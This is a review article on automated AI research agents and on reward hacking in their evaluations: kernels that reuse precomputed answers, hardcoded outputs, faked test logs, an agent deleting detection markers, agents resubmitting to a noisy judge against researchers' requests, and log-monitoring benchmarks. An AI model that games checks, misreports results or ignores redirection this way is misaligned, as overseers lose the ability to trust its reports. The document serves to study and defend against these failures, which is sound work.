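The measure is how much computing a model needs to match an expert's score. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours and the model needs about 17, the model's multiplier is 2.3. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best expert attempt at each as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly.

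The trend depends heavily on the measure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, which would multiply it by 16 in a year. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, a factor of 1.8 per year, with no recent acceleration. Both trends can hold because extra computing late in a project usually adds little to the score, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's level much earlier.

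The tasks were different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw. Sherburn's agents received a fixed problem and a score they could use to see when an approach wasn't working. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to work that out from criticism in words and decide for themselves what a convincing experiment would be. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with more papers and with models such as Opus 5, which would help show how much of the difference comes from the model.

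InnovationEval suggests that a score isn't enough by itself, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had one and still couldn't match a method they probably knew. Their task was also harder because they had to beat a strong baseline and write the code as well as choose the experiments.

METR (2026) reached a similarly divided judgement of Claude Mythos 5.2, a still newer model. It considers the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of how well it sped up the training of a small language model. METR thinks the model is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but is uncertain. It based these observations on access to the model and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text before METR approved it.

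## Case reports from long automated searches

Some of the best-known results in automated AI research come from people who left an agent running on real code for hours or days and then published what it found. Few of these searches had a comparison group, and people mostly publish the ones that worked. If 200 developers each ran an agent overnight and one in twenty got a result worth writing about, readers would see about ten successes and none of the 190 failures. A case report can be good evidence that an agent found a particular improvement if the improvement was carefully checked, but it can't show how often such searches succeed.

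### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a simple loop in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent can edit only one file, the training script. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and measures the loss on unseen text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. If not, it restores the previous version and tries something else.

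Karpathy let the agent run for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and that applying all 20 to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the small model had a depth of 12 and the larger one 24, and the training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

The count of 20 is weak evidence by itself. If a useless change had a 3% chance of beating the current best by luck, 700 useless changes would produce about 21 "improvements". The result on the larger model is much better evidence, because the search never used that model. It shows that the 20 changes help as a group, though some may do nothing. The larger model is still tiny by commercial standards. Finding out what the agent added would also require running an ordinary automatic tuner for the same two days.

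A practitioner's account published by O'Reilly describes how the same loop can fail unnoticed. The agent ran 40 experiments overnight, kept nine changes and improved the loss by 5.9%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates, which fitted more updates into each five-minute training run. A longer run might not benefit in the same way.

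Experiments 30 to 38 then produced nothing worth keeping. The practitioner read the logs and traced this to a linter, a program that automatically tidies code. The agent had set one learning rate to 0.5, but after each save the linter lowered it to 0.3. Because the agent compared saved versions of the code and never checked the file that ran, it spent about four hours testing a setting it hadn't chosen.

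The losses were accurate, but the agent attributed them to the wrong settings. More seeds wouldn't have helped, since the linter would have changed the file in every rerun too. The practitioner's remedy is three lines of code that confirm the file is unchanged before each experiment.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. On the original track, entrants can change almost anything except the data, and the shortest training time wins. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) gives a later record of 1.32 minutes. Muon, the optimiser that did well in the re-tests against AdamW, came out of this contest.

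A newer track counts training steps instead of time. The model and data are fixed, and entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and the initial weights. An optimiser that takes fewer but slower steps can therefore win, although a developer might not want to use it.

Entrants have to show that a record isn't due to a lucky seed. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, used a test close to the contest's own rule when it ran agents on this track. Each claim needed eight training runs with an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. The margin is

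3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141 ≈ 0.004 / √8

According to Prime Intellect, this makes the chance of passing by luck alone about one in a thousand. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for single runs and 0.00046 for an average of eight, so the margin is about three times the standard deviation of the average. The seeds were fixed because some models had earlier exploited the freedom to choose how many runs to count.

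The one-in-a-thousand chance applies to a single claim. An agent that submitted 100 recipes, each of which truly fell just short, would have about a 10% chance of at least one false record.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week attempt in May with two agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They carried out about 10,000 training runs. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

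The gain passed the contest's noise test, but it was only 2%, and the agents had a lot of help. Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or fixated on one method. The agents could also read other entrants' proposals. Opus 4.7 found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that was a key part of its winning recipe, only because a restart led it to look at new human entries. In a separate attempt, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

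Some of the agents' mistakes resembled those of human researchers. They sometimes tried a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, which can make a good method look bad. They also kept adding components and rarely tested whether the older ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Opus 4.7 remove unnecessary parts and retune some of the settings, the record improved by about 20 more steps.

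Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the company repeated the test in August without internet access. It launched 153 agent runs across 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other entrants' ideas | Yes | No |
| Agents' starting point | 3,500 steps | 3,290 steps |
| Best agent result | 2,930 steps (Opus 4.7) | 2,726 steps (Fable 5) |
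| Human record at the time | 2,990 steps | 2,600 steps (claimed, not yet accepted) |

The best agent had improved by about 200 steps since May, even without seeing other people's work, while the human record had improved by 390. GPT-5.5 needed 3,234 steps in August, up from 2,950 in May, which suggests that it had relied heavily on human entries. But its best August run lasted only about a day, so lack of time probably explains part of the difference.

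The agents mostly found the same ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models rejected a whole approach after one seed or mistook their own coding errors for evidence against it. Stronger models reran borderline results on three seeds, ran eight only when a record seemed likely, and returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

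Prime Intellect published the weak results along with the strong ones, so the August report is closer to an experiment than to a case report. Its ranking of the models is still uncertain. For most models, the company started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Fable 5's 194-step lead over Opus 5 is well above that difference, but Opus 5's 10-step lead over the next model, Kimi K3, is below it.

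### GPU code that only looked fast

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models wrote kernels and a program kept the fastest. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. The evaluation compared each kernel's output with the correct output and then timed the kernel.

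Outside users soon reran the published code. One of them, who posts as main_horse, found that a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times was actually about three times slower than the original. The evaluation had already calculated the right answer, and the kernel's output could end up in the memory that still held that answer. A kernel could therefore skip most of the calculation and still pass the correctness check.

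Sakana AI acknowledged the error and tightened the checks on correctness and speed. The company later published a kernel benchmark that tests correctness under more varied conditions. The outside users had caught the error because the code was public and they ran it differently.

Newer systems have the same problem. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record results from an automated system on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and writing fast kernels. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports attempts to cheat on all three. Some kernels stored earlier outputs and returned them, and others interfered with the timing. In response, Recursive tightened its automatic checks while the search continued.

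Restricting what the agent can access may prevent reward hacking better than trying to detect each trick. Zhengyao Jiang of Weco, a company that makes research agents, described one search in a talk summarised by the conference site AI Engineer (2026). A loosely designed interface let test data leak to the agent in 13 ways, and a stricter one reduced reward hacking in that search to zero.

### Production and live games as tests

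A company can also check an improvement by using it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs. Language models propose changes to them, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become starting points for further changes.

Google adopted several of the results. One was a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, which AlphaEvolve developed in a simulator based on past workloads. Google's measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's total computing capacity, which would otherwise go unused. Another result made a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster and shortened the training run by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time. Engineers also accepted a simplified circuit for a future AI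 chip after verifying that it still gave the right results.

Deployment is a strong check on these gains, because a kernel that skipped some of its computation would damage the model being trained, and a rule that exploited the simulator wouldn't free any real machines. But it tests only the candidates that engineers chose to deploy, so the successes don't show how many promising candidates failed.

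Live use can also correct the score during a search. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, in which agents spent 20 days developing a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player card game. Real games were too slow for training, so the agents wrote a simulator and filled it with imitation opponents. A program trained this way can learn to exploit errors in the simulator instead of playing well.

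The program therefore also played ranked games against people, with a human pressing the keys it named. Agents replayed those games in the simulator and looked for differences. This led to 184 fixes, including 46 to the rules and card data and 73 to the way the software described the game to the program.

Live play also showed that one version was better only in simulation. The tenth version won 24.2% of its simulated games, compared with 12.8% for its predecessor, but its live rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The software connecting it to the game failed in 18 of those games. The agents also found a weakness in the early and middle game that had not shown up in the simulated test.

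Other false improvements were discovered in simulation. One search method seemed to raise the win rate by 23.6 percentage points. It tried out moves on copies of the current game, but the copies included the state of the random-number generator, so the trials revealed which cards would come next. When the agents gave the copies new random numbers, the gain disappeared. In another case, the best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to choose it but lost 0.7 on new ones. After that, the agents had to recheck every candidate on unseen seeds.

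Over 392 live games, the program's rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007. Excluding games with software failures, its earliest live version came first in 4% of 26 games, and its latest versions came first in 33% of 46 games. Ma and Wang also report that its last 20 leaderboard records were better than those of the ten highest-rated players. But 20 records are few, and the leaderboard only estimates each placing from the change in rating, so the improvement over time is better supported than the claim that the program outplays the best humans.

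A person directed AutoTavern throughout, sending 418 messages, about a quarter of which set or changed a goal. Few parts of AI development have an outside test as clear as a ranked game.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia, searches for improvements to the agent itself. Agents write modified versions of their own scaffold, and the system adds working versions to an archive from which it picks the next ones to modify. The underlying language model stays the same. Sakana AI reports that the search raised the agent's score on SWE-bench by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it.

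The agents couldn't see the tests used to check their code. But the search used scores from the same benchmark to choose among agents, so the final score is probably somewhat inflated. The developers also found gains with other language models and programming languages, which is better evidence that the scaffold improved.

Some versions of the agent cheated by producing false logs of tests they had never run. When the developers rewarded versions that did this less, one version removed the markers used to detect the false logs. Sakana AI now lists among the main problems it has seen self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment.

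The practitioner with the linter saw the same problem on a small scale. Agents checked 15 instruction files for Claude, most of which were faulty, and rewrote 13 of them. Most of the rewritten files were better, but three contained new faults, which the practitioner caught by reading the files. In one, the agent had deleted a question to the user because nobody had written down why it was there.

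AIDE², the system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, separates the agent from its test more strictly. An inner agent works on a set of AI development tasks and sees only a public score. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The system grades each new version on private data hidden from the inner agent, with a fixed budget per task, and keeps the version only if the grade goes up.

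AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs of the same search accepted only two and four rewrites, so someone who had read only about the main run would expect too much from another.

The outer agent saw the private grade after every rewrite, so the private data was no longer a held-out test for the search as a whole. Weco therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, where it matched or beat the human-designed agent. One of the benchmarks involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the search. An earlier version from the same run did better than the final agent on two of the four.

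Some of the accepted rewrites made practical changes, such as pursuing several approaches at once and giving the language model short summaries instead of the full history. Others did less than they seemed to. For example, one rule was meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but it adjusted the scores without changing their order, so it never affected the choice.

Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The fix was sensible, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. It can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

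Weco also measured reward hacking on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The agents wrote kernels that scored well in isolation, and Weco checked whether the speedup remained in real training. Reward hacking fell from 21 cases (55%) for the original agent to 12 (32%) for the final one. The human-designed agent had 15 cases, but its difference from the final agent could easily be due to chance.

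For self-improvement to accelerate, an improved agent would also have to be better at improving agents. Weco tested this by putting an improved version in the outer role, where it improves other agents, and comparing it with the human-designed agent over three runs each. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved version and 0.782 with the human-designed agent. This result is inconclusive and does not establish that self-improvement accelerates.

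### The cost of checking

Checks like these use a lot of computing. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how much, using agents that updated their scaffold or notes as they worked through a sequence of programming and terminal tasks. The "tax" is the number of tokens spent on improving the agent rather than doing the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that proposed changes and then reran earlier tasks to see whether the changes helped. They compared these methods with an agent that never changed and with a much simpler method. After every four tasks, the simpler method had a language model look at recent failures and revise one short note of advice, without checking whether the new note was better. The table combines results from two language models on two sets of tasks.

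| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Share of improvement tokens spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | – |
| One short note, unchecked | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

All three methods used more tokens on improving the agent than on the tasks themselves, and checking alone took roughly half or more of their tokens. The note did at least as well with about a third of the total tokens. That difference in tokens is far too large to be chance, but the note's lead of 2 to 4 points in accuracy could be, since there were only 194 tasks and Zhang and colleagues call for repeated runs.

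This doesn't mean developers should stop checking. A short note can't do much harm, but an unchecked change to a scaffold's code can break the agent. The task sequences were also short. After each set of 15 programming tasks, the agent lost everything it had learned, so an improvement that took a lot of resources had little time to prove worthwhile.

The checks also gave imprecise scores despite using many tokens. Each used only the last two or four tasks, so one different task result would change the score by 50 or 25 percentage points. On one set of tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the tasks for each check more carefully and using fewer tokens to retest old versions.

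Weco had a similar problem with AIDE², where testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing one. Weco used a cheaper language model for the inner agent, and this model did as well as more expensive ones at the budgets Weco had set. Even so, more runs would have cost too much, so the experiment on acceleration had only three on each side.

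## How often research agents report false improvements, and which safeguards help

Researchers need a record of every run, including those that would normally go unreported, to measure how often agents report false improvements. Studies with such records found rates from about 2%, in the heavily guarded August alignment study, to more than 70%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Some counted deliberate exploitation, where an agent tries to raise its score by a method it recognises as illegitimate. Others also counted careless method, such as testing on too little data or copying a number from the wrong experiment. Both can make a useless change look like an improvement, but they need different safeguards.

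### Scientific tasks with the test set in reach

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could improve on the best published models for scientific problems, such as finding dead trees in images. In a pilot, they gave an agent the paper, code and data for 12 tasks, as the original researchers had released them. The agent severely gamed the evaluation in 5 of the 12. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 72%.

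They sorted the gaming into four categories:

- Selective reporting. The agent tested on a favourable part of the test set and presented that score as the main result.
- Test-set contamination. It used information from the test set to choose models or settings.
- Metric manipulation. It changed the evaluation code or replaced the official metric with its own.
- Direct hardcoding. It wrote final outputs into the code or copied predictions from earlier runs.

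Hardcoding is difficult to do by accident, but the other three can result from carelessness. Scientific code often comes without a clear metric, a fixed test set or a complete evaluation script. The agent then has to supply what is missing, and it can easily do so in a way that makes its results look better.

Zhong and colleagues therefore rebuilt the tasks. They reproduced each published result, fixed the split between training and test data, and blocked the research agent's access to the test set. One agent did the research, another ran the finished model on the test set, and a third checked the logs for misconduct. Four research agents worked on 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks, with 12 hours and eight GPUs per run.

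The auditor flagged none of these runs. It had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, and auditors from other model families agreed with it when they rechecked half of the runs. But four agents attempting 25 tasks each produced only about 100 runs, so the true rate of cheating could still be up to about 3%. The rebuilding changed many things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

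On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one agent beat the best published result. The average gain ranged from 4.4% for OpenAI's Codex to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. These gains are fairly credible because the agents never saw the test data. But two benchmarks, with gains of 64% and 46%, account for more than half of Opus's total gain, and without them its average would be 5.4%. Opus also fell slightly short of the published result on two benchmarks. Most of the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting learning rates and using larger models.

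### Kernels that are fast only in isolation

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), by a team at Weco, covers far more runs. The agents optimised 43 GPU kernels and solved 10 algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing. They saw only a public score, which for a kernel was its speed when run alone. The researchers also measured a private score. For a kernel, this was the speed of a whole training program that used it, and for an algorithm problem, it was the result on the full set of test cases.

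They planned for three models to attempt every task three times in each of five configurations, for a total of about 1,900 kernel runs and 450 algorithm runs. They counted a result as reward hacking when the public score improved and the private one did not. 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the algorithm results met this definition. The table gives the rates for the basic configuration.

| Model | Kernels | Algorithm problems |
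|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 71% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 33% |

Claude had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on algorithm problems, so neither figure shows how the model behaves in general. On kernels, the problem also became more common as the search went on, rising from 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

These figures measure false improvements better than they measure cheating. If a kernel takes 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%. Timing noise could hide that gain, and a legitimate kernel would then count as a hack. On the algorithm problems, an agent could fail without cheating, by choosing whichever of many programs did best on a small set of cases.

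Weco later found less reward hacking in the agents that AIDE² had rewritten, but the tests in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* don't show which rewrites were responsible.

### Weak designs and deliberate exploits

The same team studied larger programs in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). (This is a different Zhao from the one who re-tested transformer changes.) They had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, in about 2,000 runs. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time, but hidden tests checked the features in combination, the way a real user would use them.

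Most agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

Zhao and colleagues read the code and found that most failures came from weak design. In one database, every type of query worked alone, but the parts didn't share information. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. One "compiler" stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, so it scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but dropped it because the fake one had a higher visible score.

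*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in data to measure how often agents would take them. In one task, records from the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of learning the general pattern, but this would fail on new sources. Seven agents made about 180 runs each, and two model judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources and 16.3% on a task with random labels, where no honest solution could beat guessing.

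Using a source's earlier values can be sensible, for example in a product that serves the same customers every day. But half of the runs included a written warning against such shortcuts, and the rate in those runs was still 54.0%. Six of the seven agents also showed that they recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that its method might not be valid in 35% of its flagged runs and submitted the result anyway. Much of the behaviour was therefore deliberate in the sense used here.

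### Careless method in AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it couldn't have appeared in the language models' training data. They set up four tests for bad scientific practice.

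| Question | Runs per system | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it choose easy benchmarks? | 1,000 with earlier best scores shown, 1,000 without | Took the first four on the list in 82% of its choices | Chose from the easiest of five groups 47% of the time with scores shown, 18% without |
| Does it use test data in training? | 20 | No, but 2 runs used partial or invented data | No, but 5 runs used partial or invented data |
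| Does it report only the flattering metric? | 40 | No, but the order of the metrics affected its choice | No, but it often used metrics of its own |
| Does it choose results by test score? | 200 for each of two conditions | Yes | Yes |

In the last test, the researchers took five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist then chose that experiment in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

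Most of these failures look careless rather than deliberate. Taking the first four benchmarks on a list doesn't raise the score. Selecting experiments by test score does raise it, but the developers built that in by showing test results to the part of the system that picks the best experiment. Papers that don't disclose partial or invented data are equally misleading whether the cause is carelessness or intent.

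*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer agents. Nine agents each wrote one paper on each of 15 open problems, and a model judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The judge almost never flagged overt cheating. The usual problem was that a paper didn't match the work behind it. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

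The pass rate depends heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first judge did.

An agent can also go wrong in data analysis by trying many analyses and reporting the one that best supports its claim. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gives an example in which Claude refused to lead with the smallest of about 30 *p*-values because that would overstate the evidence, but the study found that whether agents select results this way depends on the model and the context.

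### Searches scored by a noisy judge

An agent's behavior can also depend on how its work is scored. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact gave groups of four to six Claude agents three research tasks and a shared leaderboard. A run typically lasted 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

In one task, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts and were scored on the model's accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy rose steadily, and the human researcher thought all the agents had stayed focused. But one agent had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping one would score well by chance.

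On another task, the agents quickly reached the maximum score on the metric. They then built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The team considers this its most successful run, and a repeat run went similarly.

The third task was to collect evidence for an essay, which a model judge scored. The essay had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied by chance, so they kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher one. When the researchers asked them to return to the research, the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. A repeat with a different Claude model had a similar outcome.

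Three tasks are too few to show that model judges cause this behaviour, especially since the essay also had a fixed conclusion. But the runs suggest that agents do better work when they have no easy way left to raise their score. Resubmitting is tempting whenever scores are noisy and another attempt takes little effort, as is often the case with a model judge.

### Whether more capable models cheat less

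Concern about reward hacking in frontier models grew after METR reported in June 2025 that recent models often did it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews later developments for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Models still reward hack, and their methods have become more elaborate. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark.

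The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores in stronger models. Two other groups found that stronger models generally cheated more, with exceptions for some model families. The results may differ partly because some cases reflect careless method and others deliberate exploitation. The gaps in SpecBench come mostly from weak engineering, which is less common in more capable models. ImpossibleBench, which found the opposite result, uses tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so better engineering can't honestly raise its score.

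A loosely designed test can also make normal behaviour look like cheating. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The audit found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on one benchmark were existing fixes that the model had looked up. Programmers are often right to look for an existing fix, but a score based on such fixes doesn't measure problem-solving. The score fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the internet and the code's history.

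### Measured effects of safeguards

A few studies have compared agents or reviewers with and without a particular safeguard. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compared agents with and without a grader that they can't change. The agents worked on three small machine-learning tasks, with 240 runs for each model and set of rules. The table shows the result beside others from the studies above.

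| Safeguard | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader outside the agent's reach | Runs in which edits to the grader corrupted the score (Atinafu and Cohen) | 50% | 0% |
| Logs and code for the reviewer | Correct verdicts on whether a project had a given flaw (Luo and colleagues) | 51% | 74% |
| Written warning against shortcuts | Runs that took a shortcut (Prasad and colleagues) | 60% | 54% |
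| Agent assesses the validity of each experiment | Runs that took a shortcut (Prasad and colleagues) | 56% | 56% |
| Agent reviews its search after each gain | Kernel results with only a public gain (*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*) | 79% | 59% |
| Agent reviews its search after each gain | Algorithm results with only a public gain (same study) | 44% | 65% |

The protected grader had the clearest effect because the official score comes from a separate copy of the evaluation code, so an agent's edits to its own copy don't change it. The 50% rate of attempted tampering is less informative, because Atinafu and Cohen used two fairly weak models and counted any edit to the evaluation code as an attempt. The rate was exactly half for both models, and half of the runs used one type of agent while the rest used another, so one type may have made such edits every time and the other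 never.

When Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks, protecting only the grader left the test data exposed, and vice versa. Only protecting both stopped every attack. In ordinary runs, protecting the grader added 25% to 31% to the running time.

Even a simple external check can make a large difference. In an experiment described by Ding and colleagues, an agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but none of the claims could be verified. Its claims matched the verified results only when the system itself required evidence before accepting them.

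### Hidden tests and fresh seeds

A hidden test can keep a developer from believing a gamed score, though it doesn't stop the agent from gaming the visible test. It works best when it differs from the visible test in the way that real use does. In SpecBench, hidden tests exposed weak designs that rerunning the visible tests would not have revealed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of blatant cheating on programming problems, found that hidden tests caught very little that a model judge missed when reading the code. The two results are compatible, because a reader of the code can easily spot stored answers but can't easily tell that a large database will fail on combined queries.

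Some developers prefer to show the agent more of the tests. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding combined features to the visible tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

A hidden test also needs a sensible threshold for accepting changes. *Regimes* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop that accepted any change with a held-out gain above zero. One accepted change corrected seven answers and made six correct answers wrong. A useless change that altered 13 answers would do at least that well by chance half the time. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The system first runs the unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure the noise, then credits only gains that clearly exceed it.

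Rerunning an experiment with fresh random seeds can expose improvements that were only luck, such as those the agents in InnovationEval got by repeating their training runs. There is little evidence on how much this check improves the final product, and in Huang and Xiao's experiment it clearly helped only one of three models.

### Instructions not to cheat

Asking an agent not to cheat takes almost no effort, but the results are inconsistent. In METR's 2025 test, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs without any such request. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt said "Please do not cheat" and fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

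Newer models also vary in how they respond to warnings. The warning in Prasad and colleagues' study lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24 points and made no significant difference for four other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8 points higher with the warning. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in preliminary runs rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

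Rules against specific acts may help more than general appeals. Before their main study, Prasad and colleagues removed four such rules from PostTrainBench, including the ban on training on test data. Claude cheated in four of five runs without the rules and in none of four with them. That is only nine runs, and the warning in their main study had little effect even though it also named specific shortcuts. The rules may have worked better than the warning partly because training on test answers is harder to justify than using a pattern in the data.

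### What reviewers can find in the logs

Logs help because a finished paper leaves out most of what the agent did. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for the four flaws they studied in 800 cases, half of which contained the flaw in question. Given only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. With the logs and code, it found 78% of the flaws but also raised a false alarm in 30% of the sound cases. At those rates, if one project in ten had a given flaw, checking 100 projects for it would produce about 8 correct alarms and 27 false ones. The model was from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

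*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also found that reviewing the final report isn't enough. Many reports passed methodological review even though the agent had searched through analyses selectively.

HackBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, shows how hard it is to find exactly where an agent cheated. It contains 169 records of research runs with known cheating, including 128 in which the researchers inserted it. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the bad commands it found with how many of its accusations were right. Every record contains cheating, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would accuse an agent that hadn't cheated.

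Misattributed numbers need a different check. A program that only searches for each number in the agent's files would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right experiment. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, and a person would still have to check the rest, most of which were also sound.

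Better records make such reviews easier. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves its intermediate states and records where each result came from. When auditors checked 50 claims from each of three systems, they judged this system's claims most accurately.

Rogero warns that if developers train a model by penalising whatever cheating the monitor flags in its logs, the model can learn to hide its reasoning while it continues to cheat. The logs would then be less useful to the next reviewer.

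## AI-built evaluations and audits of benchmark validity

Hidden tests and protected graders only help if the test measures the right thing. AI systems now build some of these tests themselves, cheaply and in large numbers. An agent can debug a harness by running it, but that won't show whether the tasks are fair or whether the score measures what people think it does. People who build benchmarks often get this wrong too. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of coding agents until audits in 2026 found that many of its tasks were faulty.

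### Turning software projects into scored tasks

Public software projects are a good source of tasks for coding agents. A user reports a problem (an issue), a programmer proposes a code change (a pull request), and the maintainers decide whether to merge it. If the change came with tests, a program can use them to score an agent's attempt at the same problem.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline that collected 21,336 such tasks, all in the programming language Python. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended it to 20 languages. The newer pipeline has five steps:

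- Collect. A program searches the history of public projects for merged changes that resolve an issue and include tests.
- Set up. An agent installs each project and writes scripts that run its tests. A language model then writes a parser, which turns the printed output into a list of passes and failures.
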